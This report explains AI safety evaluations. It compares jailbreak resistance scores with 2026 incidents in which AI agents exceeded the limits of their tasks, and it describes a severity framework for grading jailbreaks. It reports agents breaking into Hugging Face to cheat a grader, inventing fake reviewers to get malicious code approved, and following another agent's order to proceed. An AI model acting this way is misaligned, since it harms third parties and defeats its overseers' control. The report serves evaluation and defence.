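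None of the 19 actions in AISI's exercises came from Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 may not have taken part, since AISI's announcement names only two of the seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in all three records, but Sol with its filters is a different tested system from Sol without them.

The jailbreak results also came too late to be used as a forecast. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, as the break-in at Hugging Face was ending, and published its results on 29 July, the day after AISI stopped its runs. The comparison can therefore only suggest whether models that resist jailbreaks also tend to behave well.

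### Whether the jailbreak scores failed

The jailbreak scores measure resistance to the kind of attack FAR.AI tested, and nobody had jailbroken the models in either incident. The incidents therefore don't count against the scores, even though a model with an excellent score went on to take part in a break-in. AISI and OpenAI set the agents a task, and the agents went beyond its limits to complete it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior".

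AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, which is better evidence against Sol's clean result.

On the other reading, the scores never concerned a model's own conduct, and people read them too broadly. The subheading of FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that the two models "did not fail once", which a buyer could take as a general verdict. The release explains further down that the test is about misuse by attackers. This reading fits the facts better, though jailbreak tests and conduct are not completely unrelated.

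The filters that make a product resist jailbreaks may also make it less likely to do certain kinds of damage unprompted. OpenAI claims that the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Nobody has tested this by repeating the incident with the guardrails on, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer, but the claim is plausible. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes attacks on the software supply chain, which is what the Mythos 5 agent attempted. A classifier that recognizes malicious code can stop it whether a criminal asked for it or the agent wrote it unprompted. The list omits social engineering without malware, so an agent's invented reviewers might get past these classifiers. A product's jailbreak score is much weaker evidence about the same model without the filters.

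During the Hugging Face incident, the agents shared an improvised message board and sometimes adopted goals that other agents had posted there. One agent paused after recognizing that it should not harm real infrastructure, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. This resembles indirect prompt injection, since the instruction came from text the agent had read and not from its user. Prompt injection tests are relevant to this weakness, and Sol had done much worse on one than Anthropic's models.

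### Resisting attackers and staying within scope

To measure whether an agent stays within scope, a tester gives it an honest task and a list of what it may do, and counts the runs in which it goes beyond the list:

out-of-scope rate = runs with an unauthorized action / all runs.

This test needs no attacker, so it has no attack success rate (ASR). For example, the bank could ask its assistant to pay an invoice that has no account number. The assistant might report the problem, guess the number or look for it in another customer's files. Only reporting the problem would be acceptable, and a jailbreak test would never give the assistant that choice.

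If resisting attack and staying within scope are separate properties, scores for them should not simply rank models the same way, a test known as discriminant validity. The few available figures fit this. Claude Mythos 5 was hijacked within 15 attacks in 2.6% of cases, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's exercises, however, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). Two models can't establish a pattern, and the two tests had very different conditions. iAfrica's figures from Gray Swan's tracker also fit, since different developers led on prompt injection and on reward hacking.

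The Hugging Face incident was closer to reward hacking, the cheating that Gray Swan measures, than to jailbreaking. OpenAI says a primary cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. Many of them had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check, and the agents' scores did not improve.

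Task difficulty seems to matter a great deal. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. AISI also found that errors in its instructions had led some agents to believe they could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. Other agents went beyond the limits even though they had what they needed to solve it, so difficulty is only part of the explanation. But a test with only solvable tasks would probably miss much of this behaviour.

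More reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, as it did with Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's tests, but it may also make agents more likely to exceed a task's limits. OpenAI found that some of its agents tried increasingly risky strategies outside those limits as they used more reasoning effort. These observations come from different models, so they don't prove that more reasoning causes both effects. Still, a developer who raises the reasoning setting to improve the jailbreak score could make the agent more likely to overstep, which is a good reason to run both kinds of test at the same setting.

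### What the incident reports cannot show

A confirmed case shows that a model can act outside its permitted scope, but not how often it does so. AISI says it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

The 8% figure (10 of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of any general rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give a worse estimate, because most of them belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. If the runs had been independent, the 95% intervals would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol, but they would apply only to these exercises with these safeguards off. The Hugging Face incident is even harder to turn into a rate, because its agents shared discoveries and divided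 up the work, so they were not separate trials.

AISI also had no written definition of an unsanctioned action when the runs began. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to use the internet only for certain purposes, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. Its staff catalogued the 19 actions afterwards. Most people would agree that inventing people to get malicious code approved is unacceptable, but whether milder cases are acceptable depends on where the limit is, and a tester should set it beforehand.

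Public cases are also an unreliable sample because they include only what somebody noticed. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. An internal team saw some of it in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security alert in July didn't understand its significance. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. The true number of cases is therefore probably higher than the public number, though nobody knows by how much.

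It is also uncertain whether the agents knew that their targets were real, and AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. At Hugging Face, one agent described the plan in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely there. Willison (2026) finds AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. Those conditions are a good reason not to apply the results to ordinary products, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. They cast less doubt on what the runs suggest about the models themselves, since removing a filter makes harmful actions possible but doesn't explain why an agent chooses them.

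Most of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything when it published its report on 26 August. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day, and AISI plans to have METR review AISI's own incident too.

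### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

A jailbreak success rate doesn't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which grades individual jailbreaks of cyber safeguards. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework would not apply to the July incidents, because the agents went out of bounds without a jailbreak.

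A grader scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales.

| Scale | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | The model performs about as well in an attack as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
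| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope describe how serious the jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and discovery describe how likely someone is to use it. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating, however easy it is to use, and one that gives them a great deal can't get a very low rating, however hard it is to find. Developers should still address a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary policies and security practices.

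Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in the summer of 2026, with levels from 0 to 4. In that draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain is graded level 0. For the rest, the calculated level is only a minimum, and graders may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has produced one extremely dangerous result, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with an attack success rate of 1% could therefore get a higher grade than one with a rate of 90%.

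### Two breaks with the same success rate

Suppose a tester has 50 forbidden cyber requests, 25 for help finding software flaws and 25 for malicious programs. Two jailbreaks, A and B, each get usable answers to 40 of the 50, an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%.

Jailbreak A is a template from a public forum that anyone can paste in. It makes the model's answers so much worse that they are no better than a free tool's. Jailbreak B took an expert with special access several weeks to find and needs a fairly skilled user, but with it the model works as well as it would without safeguards. Both get the top score for scope, because 40 successes must include at least 15 in each half of the test.

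| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 80% | 80% |
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 |

The rule for capability gain ranks B as more serious than A, because B gives attackers everything the model can do and A gives them nothing new. Simple addition would rank A higher. A developer with time to fix only one should fix B.

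The scores can change even if the model doesn't. If someone posts B online, its ease of discovery rises from 0 to 3 and its sum from 7 to 10. If free models later become as capable as the one B unlocks, its capability gain falls to 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but it would get the lowest grade today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

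FAR.AI's results contain only some of the information needed for such a grade. Its 75% threshold measures breadth, and its cost estimates measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, but it did not measure capability gain, which matters most in the Forum's rating.

### Objections to the scheme

When jailbreaks are graded by how much capability they give attackers beyond existing tools, one company's release of a powerful model with weak safeguards lowers the severity ratings for jailbreaks of every comparable model, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The lower ratings fairly reflect how much danger each jailbreak adds. But they could also give every developer little reason to fix its jailbreaks, even though the total danger has increased.

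A low score for scope can also mislead. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The Forum's floor for capability gain should keep graders from underrating a narrow but powerful jailbreak, if they recognize how powerful it is.

Adding the scores assumes that a point on one scale is worth about as much as a point on another. This would make sense if every point multiplied the danger by the same amount, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Anthropic describes its own levels as roughly logarithmic. The Forum would need evidence that moving from 1 to 2 for ease of discovery increases the danger about as much as the same move for scope.

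Security teams have had similar problems rating software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in two decades of such ratings, including CVSS, the standard severity score, and EPSS, which uses data on real attacks to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The Forum's likelihood scores instead depend on a grader's judgement of how easy a jailbreak is to find and use, but an easy jailbreak may still attract few attackers.

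The graders may also have a conflict of interest. The Forum's members build many of the models that its framework will cover, and a developer has a reason to give jailbreaks of its own models low scores. If outside researchers could see the scores and the evidence for them, they could challenge any that looked too low. The Forum plans to test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Having several teams grade the same jailbreaks independently would show how much the scores depend on who does the grading.

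Kumari also reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak could produce an embarrassing answer in a chatbot and an unauthorized payment in an agent with access to accounts. The Forum's rating describes the jailbreak, so the bank would still have to work out what that jailbreak could do in its systems. The framework covers only cyberattacks, so it has no grade for a jailbreak that helps a customer write a convincing letter to defraud a pensioner.
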